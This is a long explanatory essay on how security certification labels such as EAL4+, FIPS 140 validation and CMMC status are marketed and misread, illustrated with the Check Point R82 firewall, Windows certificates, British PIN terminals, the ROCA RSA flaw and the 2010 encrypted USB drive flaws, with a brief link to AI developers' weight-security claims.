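# How security certification labels are marketed and misread, and how AI developers' weight-security claims could avoid the same fate

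## What a security certificate says and what a label leaves out

A security certificate is a formal record that a named object met a named set of requirements. A certification body issues it after an independent check. The object may be a firewall, an encryption component or a defence contractor's computer systems. Governments and large companies ask for certificates because they cannot inspect everything they buy. Advertisements rarely have room for the whole record, so sellers use a label, a short phrase that refers to a certificate or a standard, such as "EAL4+", "FIPS compliant" or "CMMC ready". AI developers now use similar shorthand when they cite a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, to describe how well they protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).

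On 10 April 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified a firewall from Check Point (BSI, 2025). On the front of the record, BSI identified the product as "Check Point R82 for Gateway and Maestro Configurations", Version R82. It listed the product's functions as those of a "product specific Security Target" and its assurance as "EAL 4 augmented by ALC_FLR.1 and AVA_VAN.4". The certificate applied only to that version in the configuration the evaluators examined, and only in conjunction with a 23-page report. BSI added that the certificate was not an endorsement and carried no warranty.

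Three weeks later Check Point (2025) announced in a press release that the software had received "EAL4+ certification". A company vice president said the certification confirmed "verifiable protection for the world's most demanding environments". Further down, the release names the German office, the testing laboratory and the two added components. Check Point's web page *What is a Common Criteria Certification?* lists the same certificate as "Check Point R82 at EAL4+".

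### The fields of a certificate

| Field | In the record for Check Point R82 | What "EAL4+" keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Object and boundary | Firmware for the firewall, its management server and a load balancer, with a limited set of functions | Nothing |
| Version and configuration | R82, set up according to revision 008 of a special guide | Nothing |
| Requirements | Check Point's own list of security functions; assurance package EAL 4 plus two components | The package number, and a plus sign for the two components |
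| Attackers assumed | Attackers of up to "Moderate" potential; honest administrators; locked rooms | Nothing |
| Assessor and method | TÜV Informationstechnik and BSI, under the Common Criteria methodology | The scheme, for readers who recognise the abbreviation |
| Date and status | 10 April 2025 to 9 April 2030 | Nothing |

The certified boundary is much narrower than the product's name suggests. Vendors define it in a document called the Security Target. In its Security Target, Check Point (2025) claimed only some of the product's functions and required administrators to disable the rest for certified use. The claimed functions include packet filtering, matching traffic against known attack signatures, audit logs and administrator logins. The certification does not cover SmartConsole, Check Point's graphical management program, or any deployment spread over two sites.

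In June 2026, Check Point's *Security Advisory* warned that attackers were opening remote-access VPN sessions (the encrypted connections that staff use from outside the office) without a valid password. R82 was among the affected versions. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the earliest attacks dated from 7 May. Check Point knew of a few dozen targeted organisations and linked the intruders' later activity at one of them to an affiliate of a ransomware group. Remote-access VPN is not on the Security Target's list of functions, so a firewall in its certified configuration should not have been running it. This is an inference, because the advisory does not mention the certificate. If it is right, the evaluation did not cover the VPN, and a customer who knew only "EAL4+" could not have known that. sec-certs' *Check Point R82 for Gateway and Maestro Configurations, Version R82*,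 an entry in an independent index of certificates, still lists the certificate as active, which is consistent with a flaw outside the boundary.

Version and configuration cause more everyday problems. In *BSI Common Criteria EAL4+ R82 Version + Jumbo Hotfix*, on Check Point's forum, the user HeikoAnkenbrand asked whether the company's regular bundles of fixes could be installed on the certified version. Malcolm Levy, a Check Point employee, answered that the company does not support this, because it had certified a side branch of R82 containing code written for BSI's requirements, and an ordinary bundle might overwrite that code. Customers on the certified branch have to ask support for fixes instead. BSI foresaw the general problem. It advised users to ask the vendor to have uncertified patches certified, and to decide for themselves whether to install them in the meantime.

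One list of requirements sets out what the product must do, and another sets out how thoroughly the evaluators must examine it. Buyers of some products can rely on a Protection Profile, a standard list of functions for a whole type of product, but BSI listed none for R82, so Check Point drew up its own list. As German law provides, BSI did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. It did note that several of the firewall's RSA functions fall below 120 bits of security, meaning that an attacker would need fewer than about 2^120 operations to break them. BSI no longer regards that level as secure without considering how the customer uses the functions.

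Check Point assumed that administrators are trained and without malice, that nobody can physically reach the hardware, and that the management network is physically secure. Under those assumptions, the evaluators tried to get past the firewall's rules with methods such as malformed policies, forged network addresses and database injection. No attack of "Moderate" potential succeeded. Attack potential is the Common Criteria's grade for the time, skill and equipment that an attack takes. BSI made no finding about attackers above Moderate, whom some of the "most demanding environments" in the press release presumably face.

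Check Point applied for the certificate, and TÜV Informationstechnik, a German laboratory that BSI recognises, did the evaluation. The laboratory repeated part of the vendor's tests and then ran its own on two of the twelve gateway models that the Security Target lists. Testing only two is less of a limitation than it seems, because all the models use similar hardware and the same firmware package. The laboratory's detailed technical report is confidential, so a buyer has to rely on BSI's summary of it.

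BSI vouched for the product as of the date of certification, and recommended that users who need current results have it re-assessed regularly, for example once a year. The level at which the certificate is recognised also depends on the buyer's country. Check Point's release accurately advertised acceptance "across more than 30 nations". But according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members of the international recognition arrangement treat a certificate at EAL 3 or higher as EAL 2 unless it rests on a jointly developed Protection Profile. Check Point's certificate does not, so it counts as EAL 2 under that arrangement. A separate European agreement recognises it up to EAL 4. Neither agreement recognises AVA_VAN.4, the tougher vulnerability analysis behind the plus sign.

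This information is public. BSI requires certificate holders who advertise to refer to the certification report and to give customers both the report and the Security Target. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* likewise requires that the two documents always accompany a Common Criteria certificate. Check Point's release pointed readers to the official details. But the label appears in product lists and sales talks without these documents.

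### Three schemes

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are an international standard for evaluating the security claims of IT products. National bodies such as BSI run the scheme, and laboratories they approve do the testing. Common Criteria's *News and Events* counted 18 national schemes that issue certificates in 2023, and 36 countries in the recognition arrangement by August 2025. An evaluation covers a product, or the part of it inside the evaluation's boundary, and the buyer gets a certificate, a report and a Security Target. Governments differ on how much weight to give these documents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* tells buyers not to judge risk by an evaluation alone. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because it thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, though it still recognises other countries'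 certificates.

FIPS 140, now in its third version (FIPS 140-3), is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware, software or firmware that does a product's encrypting. According to *Cryptographic Testing*, by the testing laboratory atsec, the US standards institute NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme and issue the certificates. An accredited laboratory tests the module, the programme verifies the testing, and the buyer receives a certificate number to look up. The entry for that number gives the module's version, its operating environment where relevant, and a status. It may also carry a caveat. According to NIST, "When operated in approved mode" means that the module can also run in a mode that is not approved. In a newsletter, atsec (2023) quoted the programme's notice that it would move every module validated under the older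 FIPS 140-2 to a "historical" list after 21 September 2026, while still supporting their use in existing systems. On that timetable, a brochure that says "FIPS 140-2 validated" now refers to a historical entry.

The US Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) set up a scheme to verify that the Department's contractors have put in place the measures needed to protect two kinds of sensitive but unclassified government information. Assessors examine a contractor's information systems, not the products it sells. The Department sees the resulting status in its supplier database. Under the procurement rule in the Federal Register (2025), each assessment gets a ten-character identifier, and the database lists these identifiers by information system. A company with several systems may therefore hold a status for one and none for the rest.

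### Strength and assurance

CMMC also shows most plainly a distinction that applies to all three schemes, between the strength of a protection and the assurance, or grounds for believing, that the protection is there. A digest of the rule by the assessment firm Coalfire Federal (2024) lists the possible statuses, including "Final Level 2 (Self)" and "Final Level 2 (C3PAO)". Contractors with either status claim the same level of protection, but the first kind checked themselves and the second were checked by a C3PAO, an independent assessment organisation. The Defense Department keeps the strength and the assurance together by defining a status as "level and assessment type".

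A Common Criteria certificate lists functionality and assurance on separate lines, and the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) belongs to the assurance line. For example, Check Point's firewall locks an administrator's account for 30 minutes after three failed logins. A higher EAL would mean that the evaluators had checked more rigorously whether the lockout works as described, not that the firewall allowed fewer attempts or locked accounts for longer.

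The separation is not perfectly clean. AVA_VAN.4 requires evaluators to attack the product at a set grade of difficulty, and the product fails if those attacks succeed. Passing is therefore some evidence of strength, within the boundary and against the attackers assumed. But a reader cannot tell from the "+" in the label whether it stands for AVA_VAN.4 or only for ALC_FLR.1, which concerns how the vendor handles reported flaws.

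Inflation, the use or reading of a label to claim more than anyone checked, takes a different form with each certification. With EAL grades, buyers assume that a higher number means a product is harder to attack, when it means the product was examined more. The EAL 4 grades that Microsoft's *Common Criteria Certification* listed for versions of Windows in 2005 were open to that misreading. With FIPS 140, people assume that validation of one part covers the whole product. A USB drive can contain a validated encryption module and still open for a thief if the software around the module checks passwords badly. With CMMC, people treat an intention or a self-score as a result, as when a contractor calls itself "CMMC ready". Coalfire Federal's list of statuses includes only "Conditional" and "Final" ones, not "ready".

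## "EAL4+": a grade of checking effort sold as a grade of security

The Common Criteria define seven Evaluation Assurance Levels. Each is a fixed package of checks, and each asks more of the evaluators and the vendor than the one below. In the text of Common Criteria (2022), the scale balances the assurance a buyer gains against the cost and feasibility of gaining it. Going up a level brings more material into the evaluation:

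| Level | Name | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests against a specification, the user guidance, a search of public sources for known flaws |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The basic design, the developer's own tests, delivery procedures |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Security at the developer's premises, broader test coverage |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Some of the source code, the development tools, a harder search for vulnerabilities |
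| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | The internal structure of the code, attacks of moderate difficulty |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of the security policy, the whole of the source code |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal design, independent tests of every security function |

Semi-formal and formal documents use a restricted or mathematical notation so that evaluators can check them for gaps and contradictions. Few ordinary products reach the levels that require such documents. The usual reason, given in Microsoft's *Overview* of its Windows 2000 certificate, is that the standard's drafters intended EAL5 to EAL7 for products built with specialised security engineering, which leaves EAL4 as the practical ceiling for the rest.

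A higher grade is useful only if the evaluators checked requirements that suit the buyer. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, gives a contrived example. A customer needs software that paints the screen black. Shapiro builds software that very reliably paints it red and gets it evaluated at EAL4. The software has a genuine EAL4 grade but is useless to that customer because it was evaluated against the wrong requirement.

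### The plus sign

A plus sign after the level means that the vendor went beyond the package, either by adding a component from a family that the package leaves out or by replacing a component with a harder one from the same family. Either way, the vendor has to justify the change. The standard does not allow an EAL with a component removed.

Check Point did both with its R82 firewall. It replaced EAL4's usual vulnerability analysis component with the tougher AVA_VAN.4, which EAL5 includes, and added ALC_FLR.1 from the flaw remediation family, which is not part of any EAL. The plus sign on Microsoft's Windows certificates stands for a single component, ALC_FLR.3. According to Microsoft, flaw remediation requires a vendor to have procedures for tracking security flaws, working out corrections and getting them to customers. Those procedures are useful to anyone running an operating system that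 needs constant patching, but they have no bearing on how hard the evaluators tried to break in.

Even articles written to explain the "+" get it wrong. An undated one on GovLoop, a website for government staff, says that it means ALC_FLR.2, a US government requirement for timely patches. But Check Point's certificate has a lower component of that family plus the vulnerability analysis, and Microsoft's has a higher one. The article also calls an EAL without a Protection Profile effectively meaningless unless it has a plus, although no added component can make up for missing requirements. Redmond Magazine's *Windows and Common Criteria*, otherwise a careful guide, takes ALC_FLR.3 to mean that Windows would not need re-evaluation after each security fix. But the evaluators had looked at Microsoft's procedures for producing fixes, and could not have looked at fixes that did not exist yet. Check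 Point's firewall has a flaw remediation component too, and BSI still warned the firewall's users about uncertified patches.

Sellers have taken advantage of this confusion. Secure Computing, which made the Sidewinder firewall, described its EAL4+ on its website as "far stronger than other vendors' EAL4 ratings", according to a reader's comment on TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News*, a blog post about the 2005 Windows certificates. The comment does not list the components behind the plus. If they included a harder vulnerability analysis, the evaluators may well have attacked Sidewinder more seriously than other evaluators attacked rival products. If they covered only flaw remediation, the company was boasting about its patching procedures. Google has since used a plus sign too, in "Security Level 2+" for its AI model weights.

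### Windows, 2002 and 2005

Windows 2000, certified on 25 October 2002, received the same grade as Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, certified in December 2005. Microsoft gave the Windows 2000 result as "EAL 4 + Flaw Remediation", and Redmond Magazine reported the same component, ALC_FLR.3, that Microsoft named in 2005. Writers often gave the earlier grade as EAL4 and the later one as EAL4+, which made it look as if the grade had improved.

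Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a US contractor with an accredited laboratory, did both evaluations. For Windows 2000, it tested three editions with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on listed Compaq and Dell computers. According to Redmond Magazine, the evaluation left out e-mail services, web-based applications, firewall functions, the certification authority and Terminal Services. A customer who changed any of the listed conditions could no longer claim that the system met the grade.

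Microsoft chose the Controlled Access Protection Profile for these evaluations. The US National Security Agency published that version of the profile in 1999, but its requirements, which cover matters such as logins, file permissions and audit records, came from "C2", a class in a Defense Department standard of December 1985. The profile assumes that the machines sit in physically protected rooms, that competent people administer them, and that any other system they communicate with is "under the same management control". TaoSecurity took this last assumption to imply that the evaluated system should not be a publicly accessible server, although many customers bought Windows Server for that purpose.

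In its press release, Microsoft (2005) described the Common Criteria as a standard for ensuring that products "conform to stringent security requirements". It named the component behind the plus in the first sentence, but it identified a Protection Profile for only one of the six products, the Certificate Server, and did not mention the assumption of a single management domain. It pointed instead to more than 20 "real-world scenarios" that SAIC had evaluated. Those scenarios did add to the evaluation, and Microsoft had also gone beyond the profile in the Windows 2000 evaluation, with file encryption, virtual private networks and directory services. But in the Windows 2000 Security Target, Microsoft still assumed that the whole network was under one administration.

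The claims became stronger as they moved further from the certificate. A Microsoft employee announced the news on a company blog under the headline *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4*, which went on to call this "a measure of how secure" the two systems were. In the last line of the post, the employee conceded that configuration, operation and maintenance mattered equally. A trade press article, *Windows XP Gets Independent Security Certification* (Naraine, 2005), called EAL4+ "the highest level granted to a commercial product". That phrase is not in Microsoft's release, and it may be a shortened version of the company's point about the practical ceiling. It was also wrong if a reader of the security writer Bruce Schneier was correct that the XTS-400, a commercial system, had an EAL5+.

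Microsoft's own staff objected to comparing products by grade alone when SuSE, a Linux distribution, also had an EAL4+. In *The importance of Evaluated Configuration*, on another Microsoft blog, Keith complained that buyers working from a checklist would rate Windows and SuSE as equal, although SAIC had evaluated more of Windows. The complaint is fair, and it applies to any two products with the same label and different Security Targets.

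### What the Windows certificate was worth

Shapiro wrote the best-known criticism of the Windows certificate in 2002, within a week of the award. By 1 November, Hughes (2002) had questioned parts of that criticism on a cryptography mailing list.

One of Shapiro's two complaints was about the requirements. The profile was meant for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for "inadvertent or casual attempts" to get past security, not for determined, well-funded attackers. Shapiro read this as advice not to connect the machine to the internet, use e-mail or install software from anyone less than fully trustworthy. Thorough checking could not help much, because it would only make a buyer surer that Windows met an inadequate list of requirements. Shapiro granted that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix-based systems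 did no better.

The other complaint was about the checking itself. Shapiro wrote that EAL4 was like an audit in which the accountant confirms that the paperwork exists but never checks the figures. Evaluators inspected essentially none of the code and did not have to examine the software at all.

*On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) showed that this was wrong. The official evaluation methodology required evaluators at EAL4 to examine a subset of the implementation. They chose the subset themselves, with attention to complex or ambiguous parts, and were to keep sampling until they were satisfied. They also ran independent tests, analysed vulnerabilities and visited the development site. Jarvis agreed that the profile's requirements were too weak for a machine on the internet, but thought that people who compared products by EAL alone had only themselves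 to blame, since they could have read the Security Target.

So Jarvis has the stronger argument about the code. But a subset of Windows 2000 could be a very small part of the system, since Jarvis cites an estimate of 60 million lines for the whole. The methodology also doesn't support Microsoft's 2005 wording, "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level", unless SAIC did much more than it had to. And the methodology required the product to withstand only attackers of low potential, whereas BSI's evaluators attacked Check Point's firewall at the "Moderate" grade.

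Hughes had pointed out that the profile refers to a "moderate" level of risk, which seemed to contradict Shapiro's reading. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) replied that the word was unfortunate and attributed it to "grade inflation" among the people behind the Common Criteria. Shapiro wrote that they worried the public would think assurance impossibly difficult, and so tended to exaggerate modestly what the levels achieved. If so, the scheme's own vocabulary was already somewhat inflated before any marketing.

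Microsoft still had a reasonable case for getting the certificate. A US policy in force from July 2002 told federal agencies to buy only evaluated commercial products for national security systems, and many government customers wanted conformance to this particular profile. The company also argued that an independent laboratory kept vendors to "truth in advertising", and that the configuration guides it had to produce helped customers set Windows up safely. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security engineering strategy, told Naraine that the result validated the products' security features and functions, which is a sound description of what SAIC did. Microsoft went further in its overview, claiming "a higher level of assurance that the product is secure" while conceding that certified products could still have vulnerabilities. Redmond Magazine more accurately called Windows 2000 "securable".

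Schneier (2005), in *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification*, asked whether the Windows certifications proved only that EAL4+ "isn't worth much". For a Windows network under one administration, with trustworthy users, the certificate was good evidence that logins, permissions and audit records worked as described. A customer putting a server on the internet could learn very little from it.

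### A terminal with an evaluation and no certificate

Windows had real Common Criteria certificates, but Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, found the Common Criteria name attached to a product that had no certificate. They examined two of the terminals most widely used in British shops for entering card PINs, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they had bought online for under $20 each. Visa had approved both. The Ingenico had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation.

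British bank cards of the time exchanged the PIN and card details with the terminal unencrypted. Anyone who tapped that connection could make a counterfeit magnetic-strip card and use it in cash machines abroad. In the Ingenico, Drimer and colleagues reached the data line with a bent paperclip, through a hole in a compartment meant for expansion cards, without triggering the tamper sensors. They did it again for the BBC on a terminal in a London shop. On the Dione, they used a 4 cm needle through a 0.8 mm drilled hole. Visa's rules offered several ways to qualify, one of which required that defeating the tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal. Neither model met any of them. The Ingenico also failed the APACS Protection Profile, which required it to resist any added device for tapping PINs.

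Drimer and colleagues asked the authorities how this could have happened. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the UK scheme, answered that the Ingenico was only "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, not "certified". APACS itself had approved the terminal, based on a secret report by a laboratory it would not name, and no certification body had supervised the work. GCHQ would object if someone falsely called a device "Common Criteria Certified", but not if they called any device "Common Criteria Evaluated". Few buyers could have known the difference, since the scheme's official portal listed its certified products under the title "List of evaluated products". In February 2008 that list included no PIN terminals. One of the three researchers had seen the banks' expert witnesses rely in court on the claim that a terminal was "certified".

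APACS disputed the findings, saying that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that very few British terminals had been tampered with, and that the evaluations had not been defective. It kept the terminals in service. Drimer and colleagues replied that defendants in two criminal cases then in progress were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. They wrote in their question-and-answer page, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, that Common Criteria approval meant "not very much" for the Ingenico.

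Proper certification might not have made the design secure. Drimer and colleagues doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could protect the connection, since a thief could in principle slip a thin circuit into the card slot, an attack they proposed but had not built. But a certification body would have had to check that the Security Target was appropriate and that the laboratory had tested properly, and the report would have been public. Drimer and colleagues wanted the certification bodies to register "Common Criteria" as a trademark and act against anyone who used it without completing the process.

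### ROCA: a flaw in chips certified at EAL5+

In 2017 researchers found a serious flaw in devices that did have certificates, and at a higher grade than Windows. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that a software library from Infineon, one of the three largest makers of secure chips, produced weak RSA keys. An RSA key starts from two large secret primes, *p* and *q*. Their product *N* is public, and the system is secure only as long as nobody can work back from *N* to the primes. Infineon's library saved time by building every prime to a pattern:

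p = k · M + (65537^a mod M)

Here *M* is the product of the first 39 primes for the shortest keys and the first 126 for 2048-bit keys, and only *k* and *a* vary. Because *M* is nearly as long as the prime, little of the prime is random. Each 256-bit prime in a 512-bit key has only 99 bits of randomness.

The pattern makes the keys easy to recognise. When divided by *M*, *N* always leaves the same remainder as some power of 65537, and a laptop can test for this in microseconds. The chance that an ordinary 512-bit key passes the test is about 1 in 2^154. The pattern also makes many of the keys breakable. With a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996, an attacker who knows half the bits of one prime can compute the rest. For each guess at *a*, the pattern supplies more than half, so Nemec and colleagues could replace *M* with one of its divisors that still supplied enough bits. This cut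 the number of guesses to a practical figure. At worst, a 1024-bit key took less than three months to break on one processor core, and a 2048-bit key less than 100 years. The average was half that, and an attacker can divide the work among as many processors as he can afford. Keys of 4096 bits were still impractical to break.

Infineon had introduced the code by 2012, and Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had it. Of 130,152 randomly sampled Estonian citizens, 71,417 had identity cards with vulnerable keys. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates, and that officials knew of no identity theft. Among more than 100 million website certificates, the researchers found only 15 vulnerable keys.

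Some affected devices had FIPS 140-2 validation, and some had Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+. According to RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), the smart-card chip had EAL5+ and Infineon's security module for computers had EAL4+. This time the faulty code was probably inside the certified boundary. The title of a 2015 BSI certification report lists version 1.02.013 of the RSA library as an optional part of the certified chip, and Nemec and colleagues thought that version and its successors were faulty.

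It is less clear how the evaluators missed the flaw. Nemec and colleagues wrote that Infineon supplied the library for certification without its source code. That seems to conflict with EAL5, which requires evaluators to see at least some of the implementation, so the remark may refer to later evaluations of cards built on the chip. By law, BSI did not rate the strength of cryptographic algorithms in Check Point's product, and it may likewise have left the construction of the primes out of this assessment. In that case the chip could have passed every check in the package despite the flaw.

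The researchers had neither the source code nor the compiled library, so they worked from the statistics of keys that the cards had generated. They blamed secrecy and the certification process, which gives a product points if attackers would find its design hard to obtain. Keeping the design secret therefore makes an attack count as more difficult, but it also prevents outsiders who might have noticed the flaw from looking. One flaw does not make EAL5 worthless, and Nemec and colleagues found no weak keys in cards from five other manufacturers. But a buyer who took EAL5+ to mean that experts had ruled out basic mathematical errors was wrong.

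### The retreat from the number

Governments have since given the EAL a smaller role. When the GovLoop article appeared, apparently around 2012, members of the international arrangement accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. The article's author gave this as one reason vendors seldom went higher. In 2014 the members revised the arrangement and introduced the EAL2 limit that now applies to Check Point's certificate.

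The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which had issued the Windows certificates of 2005, went further. It now accepts only products that conform to Protection Profiles it has approved, and no longer awards EALs. This is meant to replace a general grade of effort with specific tests for each function, so that different laboratories check the same things in the same way. The 2022 edition of the standard incorporated this approach as "exact conformance", which bars evaluations from going beyond the profile's scope. It also bars vendors from augmenting an EAL, so they cannot advertise a plus sign.

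Buyers can compare products much more easily this way, which answers Keith's complaint about Windows and SuSE. But vendors can no longer earn credit for extra functions or for resisting harder attacks than the profile requires. And because a certificate's value now depends on the quality of the profile, the reform does not deal with Shapiro's first objection. The National Security Agency wrote the profile that Microsoft used for Windows, and its requirements were still too weak for the internet.

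ISO (2026) kept EALs in the new edition of the standard, and European bodies such as BSI still issue certificates with them. A buyer who sees "EAL4+" on a product with a genuine certificate can conclude that an independent laboratory studied the design, read some of the code, tested the functions on the vendor's list and tried to break them. Most software never gets that much outside attention. Even Shapiro accepted that, of two products evaluated against the same profile, the one with the higher EAL has the better rating, provided the profile suits the customer. To learn more, the buyer has to look up the product's Security Target and certification report.

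## "FIPS compliant" and "FIPS validated": a tested component taken for a tested product

Common Criteria evaluators usually examine something close to the product being sold. Under FIPS 140, a laboratory tests a cryptographic module, which may be a chip or a software library used in many products. Sellers use short labels to describe how a product relates to its module, and NIST's validation programme defines most of them. The first three rows of the table list claims from weakest to strongest, and the other three describe the status of a module's validation.

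| Wording | What NIST means by it | What a buyer can look up |
|---|---|---|
| "FIPS 140-3 compliant" | The vendor believes the product meets the standard, but the product has not gone through validation | Nothing |
| "FIPS 140-3 Inside" | The product contains a validated module, which the vendor has not altered | The module's certificate number |
| "FIPS 140-3 validated" | An accredited laboratory tested the module and the programme verified the testing | The certificate, with version, caveats and status |
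| In process | A laboratory is testing the module, or the programme is reviewing the laboratory's report | Two lists of module names |
| Historical | The certificate is over five years old, or a change in the rules has overtaken it | The old certificate |
| Revoked | The validation no longer counts, and the vendor may not cite it | The certificate's status |

"Compliant" is vaguer than the table suggests. In its answers to common questions, NIST tells vendors that they may call a product "compliant" and use the phrase "FIPS 140-3 Inside". It then defines "compliant" as a vendor's belief that an unvalidated product meets the standard. So a company that built a validated library into its product can use the word, and so can a company that wrote its own encryption and believes it meets the standard. A third company may have only an algorithm certificate, which shows that its code computes that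 algorithm correctly. NIST warns in *Validated Modules*, the introduction to its public list, that algorithm certificates do not meet the standard.

"Validated" has limits too. One certificate in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, active until November 2031, covers a software library for programs written in the Go language. It is at Level 1, the lowest of the standard's four levels. Under a caveat, the certificate gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the module, so a developer can load a guessable key into a validated module and have very little security. A certificate also covers only the algorithms it lists. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, searched 854 FIPS 140-3 records for two new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers and found that only 23 covered either one.

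A buyer learns least about the outcome from "in process", which is evidence that a vendor has paid for testing but not that the module will pass. NIST keeps two lists of these modules. The *IUT List* (2026) names modules that are at a laboratory. NIST calls it "a marketing service for vendors" and has no detailed information about the modules on it. On 28 November 2026 it had 226 modules, some dating from March 2024. A module moves to the *Modules In Process List* (2026) when the laboratory submits its report. On 30 November that list had 181 modules, nine of which the vendors had chosen not to display. Many entries were waiting for a laboratory to answer the reviewers' comments.

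### Why unvalidated encryption counts as plaintext

US federal agencies must treat the difference between "compliant" and "validated" as absolute. NIST's programme overview, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, treats unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection, so the data "would be considered unprotected plaintext". If an agency decides that information needs cryptographic protection, the standard applies, and only a validated module satisfies it.

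This rule governs what an agency may count as protection. It does not imply that unvalidated encryption is easy to break, but there is a good practical case for it. Badly encrypted data can look just like well-encrypted data, and an agency that buys thousands of products cannot check the mathematics in each one. Validation gives it a minimum standard it can apply by looking up a number. Meeting that standard does not guarantee security, since some of the devices with Infineon's weak RSA keys had FIPS 140-2 validation. Private companies can choose whether to follow the rule.

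Validation covers only the module, so NIST gives "no assurance" that a product uses its embedded module correctly. A product might call the module to encrypt files but rely on its own code to handle passwords, or run the module in a mode that the programme has not approved. The laboratory would not find out, because it tests nothing outside the module's boundary. A product that contains a validated module therefore cannot claim to be validated itself. The programme's requirements also do not cover the module's supply chain, so agencies have to look into a supplier's ownership and reliability themselves.

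### The encrypted USB drives of January 2010

In December 2009 the German security firm SySS reported a flaw in encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim. The drives encrypted files using AES, the standard US encryption algorithm, with a 256-bit key. SySS could not break that encryption, so it studied how the drives checked passwords.

A program on the user's Windows PC asked for the password. According to the press account quoted in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (Schneier, 2010), the program performed various cryptographic operations and, if it accepted the password, sent the drive a string of characters that unlocked it. The string was the same for every password and every drive of this type. SySS wrote a small tool that changed the program in the PC's memory so that it always sent the string. With the tool, anyone who found a drive could type any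 password and read the files.

NIST's *Certificate #932* shows that the module the laboratory tested for SanDisk was the "S2 FIPS DiskOnKey Controller", validated at Level 2. SanDisk's *S2 FIPS DiskOnKey Controller Security Policy* (2008), the public document that defines the module, draws the boundary around a controller chip, a small memory chip and the connection between them, all under epoxy resin. Nothing on the PC was inside that boundary. Kingston's certificate, number 929, lists the same hardware part number and two of the same firmware versions, according to a copy of the record at Cryptsoft, so the two competitors had apparently validated the same chip under different names.

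Kingston's and SanDisk's customers were buying drives, not chips. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kingston Technology DataTraveler BlackBox USB Flash Drive Receives FIPS 140-2 Certification* reported Kingston's announcement that the drive had received "FIPS 140-2 Certification", but the certificate number Kingston gave was the chip's. SanDisk's announcement, carried by StorageNewsletter, described more carefully what NIST's standards covered (module design, strength of algorithms and resistance to physical intrusion), but it also presented the whole drive as certified. The reseller CDW-G went further, telling buyers that the SanDisk drive, with its Level 2 certification, "caters to the ultra-sensitive security requirements" of government agencies and financial institutions.

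In its first response, reported in Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010), NIST thought the flaw came from "the software authorizing decryption, rather than the cryptographic module". It had not revoked the certificates but was investigating whether to change the certification process. The vendors agreed about the source of the flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*, Verbatim and SanDisk issued new PC software and maintained that the hardware was unaffected, while Kingston recalled three ranges of drives.

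NIST was right about where SySS attacked, but it was too lenient about the module. SanDisk's security policy made the module responsible for authenticating users by password. The policy put the chance of a random guess succeeding at 1 in 62^4, or about 1 in 15 million, and said the module locked users out after at most 100 failures. Kingston said its own certified module provided authentication "independent of the host software and hardware". If SySS was right, the chip unlocked for anyone who sent it one constant string, and the only step that depended on the user's password took place on the PC. A laboratory could have passed the chip after seeing it reject wrong strings, without noticing that the correct string was always the same.

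There may have been a worse fault inside the boundary. *Secure USB Flaw Exposed* (Bruneau, 2010) relayed a colleague's view that the constant was the drives' internal encryption key, identical in every unit to make manufacturing easier. That would contradict SanDisk's policy, under which the module generated its own random keys. It is one analyst's reading, and NIST's statement did not support it.

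Reading the certification documents would not have helped a buyer much here. The SanDisk drive also had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL2 plus ALC_FLR.1, issued three months before SySS's report. The Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009) limited the physical scope to the drive's circuit board, but it also described the drive as receiving the password and comparing it with a stored reference. Its list of items left out of the evaluation (the PC, Windows, the management server and firmware upgrades) did not mention the login program. The evaluators admitted that they could not test the login functions through the drive's programming interface, because the only available development kit was for older devices. A careful buyer would have concluded that the drive checked passwords itself and that somebody had tested it.

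Reporters disagreed about which drives had certificates. Nextgov listed Kingston's models as uncertified, despite certificate 929, while Infosecurity Magazine wrote that all the affected drives were certified.

Schneier blamed the misunderstanding on marketing departments, which encourage customers "to equate conformance to the standard with security". That is fair, but his own summary of Level 2 as good algorithms plus some tamper resistance omits the requirements for user authentication, key management and self-tests, which SanDisk's module also had to meet. Of these, the authentication requirement should have been the relevant one.

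IronKey, a competitor, used the episode to advertise that its own drives were validated at Level 3, "a far higher standard" than the Level 2 of the hacked products. Level 3 does place more requirements on a module, including for authentication. But according to NIST, the fault was in software outside the module, which neither level covers, so the higher level alone did not show that IronKey's customers were safer.

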